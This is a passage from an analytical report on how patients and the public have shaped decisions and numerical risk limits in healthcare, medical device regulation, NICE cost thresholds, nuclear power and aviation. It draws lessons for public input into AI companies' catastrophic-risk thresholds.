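The study most relevant to risk thresholds compared what professionals decided with patients to what they decided alone. In 2010 and 2011, the health authority of Abitibi-Témiscamingue, a region of Quebec with 145,000 people, required its six local health centres to choose priorities for improving chronic disease care. The choices went into the centres' financial accountability contracts with the authority. Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues turned this exercise into a randomised trial with 83 patients and 89 professionals (*Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement*, 2014).

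At each of the six centres, patients spent a day describing their experiences of care and learning about local services, and then each voted for five priorities from a list of 37. The researchers randomly selected three centres to involve patients in the decision. Professionals at those centres saw how the patients had voted and spent two days agreeing on priorities with five or six of the patients. At the other three centres, professionals deliberated for two days without patients and did not see the votes.

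The centres that involved patients ended up with different priorities from the control centres. Patients had ranked timely appointments with a primary care provider second, but no professional at the three control centres chose it. Where patients took part, professionals moved towards it. Those centres also gave more weight to support for self-care and to patients' part in clinical decisions, while professionals deciding alone put more emphasis on reducing emergency visits and on the technical quality of treatment for single diseases.

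Boivin and colleagues' main measure was how closely patients' and professionals' rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.69 at the centres that involved patients and from 0.18 to 0.19 at the others. The difference between these changes is 0.41 (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.58). Boivin and colleagues call this a 41% increase, but it is an absolute difference on the 0-to-1 scale.

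Agreement is an imperfect measure of influence because it rises whichever side changes its views. If the patients had adopted the professionals' list, agreement would have been perfect, but the patients would have changed nothing. In this trial, both sides changed their views. Professionals became less supportive of collaboration between healthcare organisations after finding that few patients supported it, while patients became less supportive of respect and empathy, which few professionals had favoured. A citizens' panel that deliberates with a company's engineers could shift in the same way, so organisers would need to record each side's views beforehand.

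The difference between the final priorities is better evidence of influence, but it probably has two causes. The results for the centres with patients appear to include the patients' own choices, and patients made up 17 of the 61 people in those meetings, so some of the difference would have appeared even if no professional had changed their mind. The changes in the professionals' own choices suggest that persuasion also contributed. The trial can't show whether the discussion or the results of the patients' vote persuaded them, because the control centres had neither.

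The trial is also small. There are only 20 ways to divide six communities into two groups of three, so the random allocation alone can't firmly rule out chance. The low p-values that Boivin and colleagues report (below 0.01) depend on a statistical model of how much people within a community resemble one another. Only 17 patients deliberated, and none had only a primary school education, compared with 15% of all the patients in the study. Boivin and colleagues add that the communities were small and that senior officials supported the project, which may have made involvement more effective than it would be elsewhere.

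Experts had also chosen most of the options. The researchers found 1,489 indicators of healthcare quality in the literature, of which 801 met their criteria. A panel of two physicians, two managers and an information specialist then rated these on whether local clinics could measure and use them. A test group of patients and professionals commented on the shortlist, and the researchers added two more indicators. The patients in the trial could change the order of the options but not propose new ones. As in Arnstein's playground example, their choices show what they preferred among the options they were given.

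Even so, this is strong evidence by the standards of the field. *The impact of patient advisors on healthcare outcomes*, a 2017 review, calls a Canadian trial with the same design the most rigorous study it found. *Target for improvement* (Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues, 2011), the protocol, was published in the month the study ended and already named agreement with the public's priorities as an aim, so the researchers are less likely to have chosen that measure because it gave a good result. Involving patients was also cheap, at about $9,400 per centre. This added 17% to the cost of setting priorities, and discussions took 10% longer.

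Professionals at both sets of centres were equally willing to use the priorities they had chosen, but Boivin and colleagues did not follow up on what they did, so the trial did not establish whether patients' care changed. A priority in a contract resembles an AI company's written threshold, and the care that patients later receive resembles the company's decisions about particular models. The trial supports the idea that outsiders can change what experts write down, at least when an authority has required the experts to do so and has included outsiders in the process.

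### Who makes the final decision

Patients rarely make the final decisions. In 14 of the 21 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed (66.7%), involvement was limited to consultation, and much of it took place in the early phases, such as identifying priorities and designing the study. The other seven involved collaboration or co-production, and patients or families controlled none of the 21. Consultation can still change a plan, as it did in Denver, but these studies seldom show that it did. Many reported that people with experience of the condition had helped to improve the materials but did not specify what the researchers changed.

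Patients seem to have more impact when they are closer to the daily work of a trial. Interviews by Dudley and colleagues suggested that patients had more impact in the groups that advise on or manage a trial than on steering and oversight committees. This evidence again comes from interviews, not from a comparison of decisions. If the same is true of AI companies, a panel that reports to the board once a year would have less effect than one that works with the staff who draft the thresholds.

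The 2021 Cochrane review *When healthcare consumers (patients, carers and family members) and healthcare providers work together* looked for trials in which patients and professionals met regularly and made decisions about health services as equals. It found five, with 16,257 service users. None measured whether the resulting changes matched what service users wanted. One trial that recorded changes to services reported results only for the group with a partnership, so there was nothing to compare them with. Two others found little or no difference, but Cochrane considered the evidence too uncertain to support any conclusion.

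The most striking results in Wiles and colleagues' review come from programmes that gave communities a great deal of power. In four trials in Bangladesh, Nepal and Vietnam, local women's groups and community leaders helped design and run services for pregnant women. Across 83,925 births, 1,028 newborns died in the programme areas and 1,282 in the control areas. The pooled risk of newborn death was 16% lower in the programme areas (interval 9% to 23%), although results varied a lot between trials. The number of mothers who died was almost the same, at 80 in the programme areas and 78 in the control areas.

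Wiles and colleagues class these programmes as empowerment, where the public makes the final decision. But the communities also delivered the services, and no trial compared a programme that local women controlled with one that they only helped to deliver. Practical help from trusted neighbours may explain more of the lives saved than the right to decide does. The trials are good evidence for running maternity services this way, but weak evidence that giving the public authority over a technical limit would improve that limit.

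### How strong the evidence is for each outcome

The grades below reflect the reviews' own ratings, the number and size of the trials, and whether the trials compared the same work with and without involvement.

| Outcome of involvement | Best evidence | Strength | Relevance to a risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer information for patients | Two randomised trials in Cochrane's 2009 review | Moderate | Indirect: could improve a panel's briefing materials |
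| Higher enrolment in trials | Seven randomised studies in Crocker and colleagues | Moderate, for a small effect | Very little |
| Better retention in trials | Three randomised studies in Crocker and colleagues | Very low | Very little |
| Different priorities | One randomised trial in six communities by Boivin and colleagues | Low to moderate | Direct: experts chose differently with patients present |
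| Different final decisions about services or research | Five trials with few usable results in Cochrane's 2021 review | Very low | Direct, but the effect is unknown |

The evidence is thus strongest for outcomes, such as recruitment, that matter least to setting a risk threshold. One reason is that recruitment is easy to count and researchers can randomly assign thousands of patients to different leaflets. Each organisation sets its priorities only once, so even a trial with 172 participants yields only six decisions to compare. The problem is worse for AI because only a handful of companies set thresholds for the most advanced models, too few for a randomised trial of public consultation.

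Choosing priorities is also a different task from limiting a risk. The patients in Quebec could decide from experience which parts of their care most needed to improve, without weighing probabilities. A panel on AI would have to decide what chance of a disaster is acceptable in return for benefits that its members may never have seen. None of the trials in these reviews asked patients to set such a limit, although medical regulators have used studies that estimate how much added risk patients would accept for a treatment.

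## Why involvement becomes tokenistic, and whether its effect can be measured

The patients in Quebec changed what professionals decided, but many researchers say involving patients made no difference to their work. Some started only because a funder told them to. England's National Institute for Health Research has required involvement for almost two decades, and interviews with researchers help explain how a requirement can produce involvement that has no real chance of changing anything.

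### From requirement to box-ticking

For *If the funders said to me*, Gyopár, Bell and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 researchers linked to a biomedical research centre at Imperial College London in the summer of 2025. Funders came up in all but one interview, and most interviewees cited funding rules when asked why they involved the public. One senior academic said he would dress in orange every day if funders demanded it, because raising money was the only thing he had to do to survive.

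Researchers with this motive often don't know what involvement is for. For *What Difference Does Patient and Public Involvement Make* (2015), Dudley, Gamble and colleagues interviewed researchers and patients from 28 clinical trials. One chief investigator recalled that "none of us knew quite why" they should involve a patient, so they chose someone they knew who had had the injury under study. Of the 11 chief investigators who had goals for involvement beyond securing funds, seven thought it had made a difference, compared with two of the nine without such goals. These counts are hard to reconcile with the study's report that 14 of all 21 investigators saw some impact. Investigators with goals may also have been more willing to credit patients. However, researchers and patients from the same trial largely agreed about whether involvement had mattered.

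Without a clear purpose, researchers tend to consult people late and on minor points. The Imperial researchers said they often had six to eight weeks to write a grant application, and no money for involvement until they had won the grant. One research manager described colleagues who remember the involvement requirement just before they submit and rush out the patient information sheet for comment. By then the patients can improve the wording but not the research question. Other teams put a patient on the trial's steering committee, which may meet only once or twice a year. Researchers thought involvement had made a difference in 5 of 18 trials that took this approach, compared with 7 of 11 where patients helped to manage the trial.

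The person who listens to patients may also lack the power to act on what patients tell them. For *About sixty per cent I want to do it* (2019), Boylan, Locock and colleagues interviewed 36 health researchers in Britain. They found that senior staff often left involvement to junior colleagues, who were usually women and often on short contracts. One clinical researcher kept her work with patients quiet because very senior people considered it a waste of time.

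After all this, the research changes little. A basic scientist at Imperial said involvement had altered the wording of her projects but not the projects themselves. A chief investigator in Dudley and colleagues' study doubted that the patient representatives had added much: "But they're there, we can say they're there."

Researchers can then take the lack of effect as proof that patients have little to offer, which Snape and colleagues call a self-fulfilling prophecy. In their survey, only about a third of academics said that involvement adds value to research, and some respondents blamed this on academics' own half-hearted practice. The figure alone doesn't show whether those respondents are right, because academics would give the same answer if involvement really did add little.

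Nobody in these studies followed one team through every step of the cycle, and the cycle sometimes breaks. Several of the Imperial researchers came to value involvement by doing it. After hearing from people with experience of the condition, one team offered more therapy sessions and changed who could join a study. In a Norwegian survey, *Patient and public involvement in health research in Norway*, 77% of researchers with experience of involvement said it can improve the quality or relevance of research, compared with 38% of those without. The researchers with experience may have viewed involvement more favourably before they tried it.

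Gyopár and colleagues conclude that requiring involvement inevitably leads to tokenism. That is too strong a claim to base on 15 volunteers at one centre, with no comparison group whose funders didn't require involvement. The interviews do suggest that a requirement gets people involved without giving researchers a reason to listen to them. A law that only required AI companies to consult the public about their thresholds would probably have the same weakness.

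The doubts are sometimes justified. Dudley and colleagues accept that some trials would gain little from extensive involvement, and would let researchers do less if they can explain why.

### Who takes part, and on whose terms

Researchers who know exactly what they want from involvement can still exclude anyone who would challenge them. Friesen, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the impact of participatory research in psychiatry*, describe an autism research consortium that followed the guidelines on involvement in full but involved only people who accepted its basic premises, such as that autism is an illness to treat and that medication is a suitable treatment.

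Organisers can also control the agenda by how they run a meeting. *The impact of public involvement in health research* (Russell, Fudge and Greenhalgh, 2020) draws on Fudge's fieldwork with stroke survivors, who were given set times to speak and agendas that others had written. This kept the discussion on the researchers' needs, mainly grants and papers. People could have more influence earlier, when funders decide which projects to pay for. But *Is Co-production Just a Pipe Dream for Applied Health Research Commissioning?* (Tembo, Morrow and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 74 publications on that stage and found that funders mostly consulted the public and rarely explained why.

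Technical language and unequal status make it harder to object. In Snape and colleagues' survey, 70% of respondents named scientific language as a barrier and 71% named researchers' attitudes to giving up control. Among the patients and lay members in Dudley and colleagues' study, all seven who said they felt part of the research team thought they had made a difference, compared with four of the ten who did not. Some people meet open disrespect. Friesen and colleagues cite a woman who used mental health services in Scotland and took part in planning them. When she said something controversial, others muttered that she wasn't feeling very well.

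Being an outsider has one advantage, though. For *Is it worth it?*, Crocker, Boylan and colleagues (2016) interviewed 38 patients, carers and members of the public who had taken part in British health research. Some said they could ask awkward questions because they had no job or boss to worry about.

That advantage disappears if the organisers choose people who won't ask. *From tokenism to empowerment* (Ocloo and Matthews, 2016) reports that healthcare organisations often handpick one or two "acquiescent" patients, who are often middle class and less commonly from ethnic minorities. At Imperial, 11 of the 15 researchers recognised that limited resources affected who advised them, and one admitted going back to "the people that answer". Choosing a citizens' panel by lot prevents handpicking, but the organisers can still set a narrow agenda.

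Finally, researchers usually have no duty to reply. One patient told Crocker and colleagues that after eight years they had "absolutely no idea" whether anything they had done was of value to anyone. Without a reply, participants can't tell whether researchers rejected their advice for a good reason or never read it.

Ocloo and Matthews argue that involvement in healthcare is often concentrated at the lowest levels, where organisations consult patients but don't share decisions with them. Their review is selective, so it can't establish how common this is, but most of the studies Yang and colleagues reviewed also stopped at consultation. When an organisation only consults people, it alone decides which advice to keep, so participants depend on its goodwill.

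### The dispute over measurement

Involvement often changes nothing, but Staley (2015) argues in *Is it worth doing?* that trials are the wrong way to find out when it works, because involvement is not one standard intervention. It can mean a patient checking a trial protocol or a group of service users presenting results at a conference, and its effect depends on what the researchers had overlooked. If they already write clearly, for example, patients will not improve their leaflets much.

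Two British studies compared hundreds of research projects with and without patient involvement, or with different amounts of it. Both found a small association between involvement and meeting recruitment targets, but the analysts did not know exactly what the patients had done or whether the projects had any trouble recruiting in the first place.

Staley also imagines a better trial, based on a study of adoption. The researchers planned to contact birth parents whose children social services had taken into care. An advisory group of birth relatives warned that parents would throw away any envelope with the social services postmark, and suggested ordinary stamps instead. The researchers could have tested this advice by randomly assigning three local authorities to use stamps and three to use the postmark. The result might have been convincing, but Staley thinks it would have applied only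 to that project and taught other researchers very little.

Involvement is compulsory, and supporters of trials argue that an unmeasured benefit can't justify making every researcher spend time and money on it. Boylan and colleagues note that interventions in evidence-based medicine are expected to be rigorously evaluated before they come into wide use. Boivin, who led the Quebec trial, wrote with two colleagues in a 2018 *BMJ* editorial that people who are serious about involvement must be "equally serious about evaluation".

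Staley's example does not defeat this argument, because the imagined trial would test the stamps, not the involvement that led to them. To test involvement, a funder could randomly give some projects an advisory group and leave others without one, whatever the groups went on to suggest. The Quebec trial did something similar. Staley is right that the result would not predict what would happen in any one project, but a funder deciding whether to keep a requirement that covers hundreds of projects needs to know the average effect, which such a trial could estimate.

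Because so few companies set AI thresholds, each individual project matters more. Staley's alternative is practical here. Researchers would record their original plans and assumptions, what people recommended and why, which changes followed, and what happened as a result. *Public involvement and health research system governance* reports that interviewees gave two reasons for evaluating involvement, to improve it and to prove that it works. Detailed records are better suited to the first, but a dated record of a company's original plan would also be good evidence of uptake.

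Someone other than the company should keep that record, because people who organise involvement are unreliable judges of its impact. In a survey linked to Dudley and colleagues' study, all the chief investigators reported some impact, but when the researchers interviewed 21 of them, a third said there had been none. *Data Sources and Analytic Approaches Used to Evaluate the Impact* describes a review of 27 evaluation tools, most of which focused on context, process and self-reported impact. Only 7% included any test of reliability, and the reviewers recommended independent evaluators.

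Russell and colleagues raise a different worry, that measurement changes what people do. The National Institute for Health Research counts workshops and staff, which gives researchers a reason to hold workshops. One of its working groups also defined impact as "changes, benefits and learning", which leaves no obvious place for harm. These are good reasons not to count workshops, but they aren't reasons to avoid checking whether a decision changed.

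People who volunteer to be involved in research mostly want that involvement assessed. None of the 38 whom Crocker and colleagues interviewed was completely opposed. They thought assessment could improve involvement, persuade sceptical researchers, reduce tokenism and justify the cost. One carer called involvement a big investment, "and so we ought to be contributing something". They disagreed about using numbers, and some feared that simple measures would miss what happens when patients and researchers develop an idea together. One patient asked whether anyone would measure the impact of the statistician. That is a fair point, although statisticians are rarely included as tokens. Most of the interviewees had been involved for more than five years, so the interviews may under-represent people who gave up in frustration.

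Another patient said that involvement can matter without changing anything, because it may confirm that a plan is sound. This makes its influence harder to measure. If a panel endorses a company's draft threshold, comparing the text before and after will show no influence, even if the company would have changed the threshold had the panel objected.

### What a right to take part can justify

Friesen and colleagues object to judging involvement by its effects alone. They distinguish the *epistemic* case for involvement, that it leads to better research, from the *moral* case, that people have a claim to take part in research that affects them. The moral case is especially strong in psychiatry, which has a history of confining political dissidents, classifying homosexuality as a disorder and treating people by force. They write that patients fought for a voice "because they have a right to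 be there". Russell and colleagues think the moral case applies to health research in general.

A company that exposes people to a risk of death plausibly owes them a say in the limit on that risk, even if they would choose the same limit as its engineers. Similarly, adults may vote without first proving that their votes improve the government.

People can be owed a say in a decision without their say improving it. Suppose a panel misreads a risk of one in ten thousand as one in a million and accepts it, though its members would have rejected the risk had they read it correctly. They have had the say they were owed, but the decision is worse by their own standards. An argument about rights therefore can't show that involvement produces better thresholds, because that requires evidence about the thresholds themselves.

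The two cases overlap. Psychiatric researchers rely on patients' own reports to know whether the patients are well, so it is hard to separate a patient's right to speak from the value of what the patient knows. Similarly, if a risk threshold should reflect what the people at risk would accept, asking them is a way to find out. But their answers are good evidence only if they understood the risk and the organisers did not steer them.

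Involvement still needs evaluating even if people have a right to it. Staley points out that people evaluate how well voting works although it is a right, and that a right only puts people "at the table" without settling who should be there or what they should do. If a company owes people a real say, someone has to check that they got one. Friesen and colleagues would do this by examining how far researchers shared power. They also fear that disappointing results would make sceptics more dismissive. That is a reason to give both justifications from the start, but not a reason to avoid evaluating involvement.

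### Signs of token involvement

Whether involvement had a real chance of changing a decision depends partly on the decision-maker's intentions, which outsiders can't see. But they can look for the following signs, which come from the causes above.

| What to check | Suggests real involvement | Suggests token involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The organiser says beforehand which decision is open | The organiser can name only a rule or a general wish to engage |
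| Timing | People take part before the main choices | People comment on a finished plan |
| Scope | People can add options or reject the plan | People choose from a fixed list or edit the wording |
| Recruitment | An independent body recruits, and critics can take part | The organiser picks people it knows |
| Contact | People deal with those who can change the decision | People deal only with junior staff, or with a committee that rarely meets |
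| Record | Outsiders can see the plan as it stood before | Nobody outside knows the original plan |
| Reply | The organiser answers each recommendation with reasons | The organiser thanks everyone |

Dudley and colleagues suggest that funders treat two of these signs as red flags: patients who sit only on a steering committee, and patients whom researchers approach only after winning the grant. Nobody has tested the whole list, and the autism consortium shows that an organisation can comply with guidelines and still exclude its critics. Attendance figures deserve very little weight, while the record and the reply deserve the most because outsiders can check them against the final decision.

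An AI company could publish a draft threshold, ask an independently recruited panel whether to tighten it, and then explain in writing why it rejected the panel's stricter number. The company would do well on most of the list even though the threshold stayed the same.

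## How public judgement has informed numerical limits in other fields

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sponsored a survey of 540 American adults with obesity about the risks they would accept to lose weight, and considered their answers when it approved a weight-loss implant in January 2015. Other regulators had set numerical limits for nuclear power and aviation long before, with much less input from the people at risk.

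### What patients would accept in return for weight loss

The FDA's respondents belonged to an online panel designed to represent a cross-section of the US population. *Patient Preference Information* (2016), an FDA guidance document that uses the survey as its model example, reports that the respondents resembled obese Americans in general. Before the survey, the researchers interviewed patients face to face to make the questions clear.

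The survey was a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose between imaginary products and never have to name a limit. The devices differed in how much weight a patient would lose and for how long, whether related illnesses would improve, the chance of death or side effects, the type of operation and the restrictions on diet. Choosing a device with greater weight loss and a slightly higher chance of death shows something about how a person weighs the two. With enough choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters to people.

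The method only works if respondents take the size of the risk into account. Researchers learn very little from someone who reacts the same way to a risk of one in a hundred as to one in ten thousand. *Patients at the Center of Regulatory Decisions* reports that the survey tested whether answers changed with the absolute size of the risk, and that the data passed this test.

The researchers used the results to build a spreadsheet tool that estimates either the smallest weight loss that would make a device's risks worthwhile or the highest risk of death that patients would accept for a given weight loss. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01% chance of dying if the device kept about 10% of their body weight off for five years. More cautious patients would want greater weight loss for the same risk.

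Respondents answered without discussing the question or hearing from competing experts, so the survey is evidence about informed individual judgement, not public deliberation.

### Maximum acceptable risk

A person's *maximum acceptable risk* is the highest risk they would accept in exchange for a specified benefit. It is a basic concept in a framework that MDIC (2015), a partnership between device companies, the FDA and others, drew up for regulators. In its simplest form, maximum acceptable risk is the value of the benefit divided by the value lost per unit of added risk.

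Suppose a choice experiment shows that the weight loss from a device is worth 0.9 to a patient on the statistical model's scale, and that each percentage point of added risk takes away 0.3. The maximum acceptable risk is 0.9 / 0.3, or 3 percentage points. The choice of scale doesn't affect this result because the units cancel. At 2 points the patient is better off with the device (0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3), and at 4 points they are worse off (0.9 - 1.2 = -0.3).

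The simple formula assumes that every point of risk is equally bad. If the first two points have a weight of 0.3 each but further points have a weight of 0.6 each, the limit falls to 2.5 points. Researchers therefore have to be careful about applying the result to risks much larger or smaller than those in the survey. This would be a serious problem for AI, where the probabilities may be tiny and the harm enormous.

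Ho, Saha and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Regarding Benefits and Risks*, call it intuitive and scientifically supported that patients vary greatly in how much risk they will accept for the same benefit. An average can hide this variation completely. For example, all patients might value a device's benefit at 0.9, while half of them worry much more than the other half about the 2 points of risk it adds.

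| | Loss per point of risk | Maximum acceptable risk | Accept 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious half | 0.90 | 1 point | No |
| Bolder half | 0.18 | 5 points | Yes |
| Averaging the two limits | – | 3 points | Yes |
| Averaging the two losses | 0.54 | 1.7 points | No |

The average limit is 3 points, which suggests that patients accept the device, although half of them would refuse it. If an analyst averaged the losses before dividing, the same answers would give a limit of 1.7 points, which suggests that patients reject the device. Any single figure for the public's risk tolerance depends on how the answers are combined, so anyone who reports one should also report how many people would refuse.

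Individual answers are less stable than averages. Sutphin, Wallace and Reed (2026), in *Means Can Be Deceiving*, asked 249 people about devices for blocked leg arteries, some of which reduced the need for repeat procedures but raised the risk of dying within five years. Each person completed a choice experiment and a threshold exercise, which varies the risk of one option to find the point where the person changes their mind. On average, the largest increase in risk that people would accept was 13.0 percentage points in the choice experiment and 13.8 in the threshold exercise. But for 48.2% of respondents, the two methods gave answers more than 2 points apart.

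Veldwijk and colleagues also found, among members of the British public, that the two methods give limits of roughly similar size for serious side effects. So these surveys can probably roughly estimate a population's limit, but they are much weaker evidence of what any particular person would accept. The agreement between methods also doesn't prove that people would act on their answers if the risk were real.

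### How the FDA used the survey

The implant that the FDA approved in 2015, the Maestro Rechargeable System, uses electrical pulses to block signals in the vagus nerve, which connects the brain and the stomach. Its main trial had missed its targets. Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, a copy of the FDA's summary of the evidence, reports that about a third of the trial's 239 participants received a sham device. After a year, patients with the real device had lost 24.4% of their excess weight, and those with the sham device had lost 15.9%. The difference was 8.5 percentage points (confidence interval 3.1 to 13.9), and the company had set out to show at least 10.

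The FDA approved the obesity device anyway. According to Nutrition Insight's *FDA Approves First-of-Kind Device to Treat Obesity*, the agency considered the trial, an advisory committee's recommendations and the survey, which had found a group of patients who would accept the risks for the expected weight loss. The committee had already concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks for the intended patients, partly because the weight loss seemed to last for 18 months.

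A rough calculation suggests that the survey's support was weaker than this sounds. The trial counted weight above a body mass index of 25 as excess. The average patient's index was 40.9, so about 39% of their body weight was excess. Losing 24.4% of that excess is a loss of about 9.5% of body weight, close to the 10% that a risk-tolerant patient would want in exchange for accepting a 0.01% risk of death. But patients with the sham device lost about 6%, so the working implant added only about 3 percentage points. The survey's example also assumed that the weight would stay off for five years.

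The risk was uncertain as well. No one in the trial died, but only 157 people received a working implant, so the trial could rule out only death rates above roughly 2%, which is 200 times the 0.01% in the survey's example. Knowing what risk patients will accept is of limited use when the actual risk isn't known precisely. This uncertainty doesn't show that the approval was wrong, because the FDA had other safety evidence and its tool could handle other combinations of risks and benefits.

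RTI International's *Patient preferences considered for the first time in FDA decision* says that the survey contributed to the decision. However, RTI helped to run the survey, and the FDA also had a favourable committee recommendation to rely on. Patients had no authority over the outcome, and the survey may have either tipped a close decision or supported one that the agency would have made without it.

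### What the FDA allows now

Patients' judgement had a clearer influence in a later case, which concerned whether a safeguard should be compulsory. Home dialysis carries rare but serious dangers, so a trained partner normally has to be present. A device company surveyed patients and found that some would accept the risks of doing it alone. The FDA's *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making* says this study informed the agency's decision to expand the approved uses of the company's machine.

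*Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* counted only five completed marketing decisions that had included patient preference data by 2020, and attributed the low number partly to uncertainty about how to design a suitable study. The FDA's current guidance, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026), replaced the 2016 version in March and covers the whole life of a device, from early trials to enforcement after it goes on sale. Gebben, a health economist at the agency, explains that some studies since 2016 have examined how effective a new treatment would need to be, which is a numerical threshold. In February 2026 the FDA's drug and biologics centres issued their own draft guidance, *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies* (2026).

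The FDA's guidance lets companies submit studies of patient preferences but doesn't require them to, and it binds neither the companies nor the agency. It also doesn't change the FDA's standards for approval. Under the 2016 guidance, evidence that many "reasonable and well-informed patients" would accept a device could support approval, even if only for a subgroup of patients. But patients' enthusiasm could not justify approving a device whose benefits did not outweigh its risks for any definable group.

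Because submission is voluntary, a company that finds its patients more cautious than expected has little reason to send in the results. If AI companies could likewise choose whether to submit public judgements about their thresholds, regulators would mostly see the ones that accept more risk.

The wording of questions also affects people's answers. The 2016 guidance cites an experiment in which people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. More of them chose surgery when they heard that 90% of patients survived it than when they heard that 10% died. The agency therefore recommends giving both the survival and death figures, using absolute numbers and testing whether people have understood them. A company that told a panel its model was "99.99% safe" would risk skewing the panel's judgement in the same way.

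### The NICE Citizens Council

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has asked a standing group of citizens about a numerical limit. NICE advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund, judging them mainly by their cost per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which equals one year in full health. In 2008 it normally approved treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Although this limit applies to cost rather than risk, setting it also requires a value judgement.

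In 2002 NICE set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public, who met for a few days at a time to discuss such judgements. In November 2008 it asked them when it should recommend a treatment that costs more than its threshold. Rx Communications' *Is it time for NICE to revise its threshold?* (2009) reports that a NICE director, Peter Littlejohns, reminded them that "there just isn't, and never will be, enough money" for every possible service.

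The members nevertheless supported many exceptions. The NICE Citizens Council's *Departing from the threshold* (2008) shows that 24 members would go above the threshold if the treatment was life-saving. Twenty-three would do so if NHS negligence had caused the illness, and 23 if treatment would prevent more harm in the future. Treating children and treatments with a major impact on the patient's family each got 22 votes.

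The health economist Alan Maynard criticised the conclusions, and they do have a problem. If the budget is fixed, £3 million buys 100 QALYs at £30,000 each but only 50 at £60,000, so each exception takes health away from other patients, whom nobody has described. A panel that considers exceptions one at a time will tend to overlook these patients because it focuses on the child who benefits.

NICE's board assesses each of the Citizens Council's reports and decides how to use the findings, according to iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016). *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health* adds that the values in NICE's decisions are ultimately those its board endorses, and lists the Council as one of several influences, including government policy, research and public consultations.

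It is hard to trace any change in the threshold to the 2008 advice. In January 2009, weeks after the Council met, NICE began to allow higher costs for some treatments that extend the lives of people close to death. That policy followed a government review of access to expensive drugs, published in November 2008, before the Council met. It also covered only a few extra months of life for the terminally ill, which is much narrower than "life-saving". Any similarity between the advice and the policy would therefore be poor evidence that NICE acted on the advice, and the same was true of many of the Brussels transport panel's ideas.

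The Council's record on other questions is clearer. NICE adopted its view that a patient's age should count only where it affects the benefit or risk of treatment. NICE rejected the "rule of rescue", the idea that the health service should try to save an identifiable person in immediate danger almost regardless of cost. Most Council members had supported some version of this rule in 2006, but NICE replied that other patients would lose the care they needed. That NICE gave a reason suggests the Council's involvement was more than token. However, the Council advised on principles and exceptions, and NICE never referred the threshold itself to it. The threshold range rose to £25,000 to £35,000 because the British government had agreed to the increase in a 2025 deal with the United States on drug prices.

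### Limits that officials and experts chose

Britain's best-known figures for tolerable risk came out of the 1983 to 1985 public inquiry into a nuclear power station, Sizewell B. Objectors could question the developer's experts at great length. The inspector, Frank Layfield, thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk and that people had too little information to understand how nuclear regulation worked. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, the safety regulator, publish guidelines on the levels of risk it considered tolerable.

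Britain's Health and Safety Executive published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992 after inviting comments. It set the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, with a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for the public near new nuclear stations. It regarded risks below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, operators had to reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

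Officials chose these numbers largely by comparing them with risks people already faced. The limit for workers reflected the risk in the most dangerous occupations, and the limit for the public was close to the average risk of dying on the road. The inquiry led to a published limit that people could dispute, but no group of citizens deliberated on whether 1 in 10,000 was the right limit. Governments have since asked citizens' panels about nuclear projects, but mainly about whether to proceed with them.

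The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted more openly about its figures. Under its 1986 safety goals, an average person living near a reactor should face a risk of prompt death from an accident there of no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000, so the goal was about 5 in 10 million a year. A parallel goal covers deaths from cancer. The commission held two public workshops in 1981 and four public meetings in 1982, invited written comments and then tried out the goals for two years. The final policy kept the 0.1% figure from the 1982 draft, perhaps because people were content with it or because the commission was never likely to change it.

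In aviation, engineers calculated the limit from past accident rates. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 potentially catastrophic system failures and divided the one-in-10-million rate equally among them, so the limit for each was one in a billion flight hours. Passengers had no direct part in setting this limit, though they could choose not to fly.

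The limit of one in a billion per hour applies to each type of failure, although people often quote it as the risk for the whole aircraft. All 100 types together may reach one in 10 million per hour. Australians in one survey wanted AI to be as safe as aviation. For an AI system that runs all year, that could mean a yearly risk of 1 in 114,000 using the first figure, or 1 in 1,140 using the second. Neither accounts for the fact that an AI catastrophe could kill far more people than a plane crash.

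### Objections to using these methods for AI

Aviation regulators could start from a long record of accidents. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of setting a limit. Testing can't provide the missing evidence either, because being 95% confident that a yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 system-years without a failure.

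Aircraft makers can't test a design for billions of hours, so they measure how often individual parts fail and calculate the chance that several fail together. This works reasonably well when the failures are independent. A second engine protects against a fault in the first, but a second copy of an AI model probably shares the first one's flaws, and an attacker who finds a weakness will keep using it. Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent. Severe reactor accidents are also rare and their estimated probabilities are uncertain, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats its safety goals as aims that guide its rules rather than as a test that each plant must pass. Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds for AI in a similarly indirect way.

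Competent analysts can also disagree about whether a model meets the limit. Suppose a panel sets the limit at 1 in 10,000, and three teams estimate a model's risk at 0.2, 1 and 5 in 10,000. The limit alone doesn't settle whether the company may release the model. This is a good reason to also ask the panel how sure the company must be that the risk is below the limit. People who would accept 1 in 10,000 as a best estimate might want it to be the top of the plausible range. The disagreement is a weaker reason for leaving the public out, since experts setting the limit would face the same three estimates.

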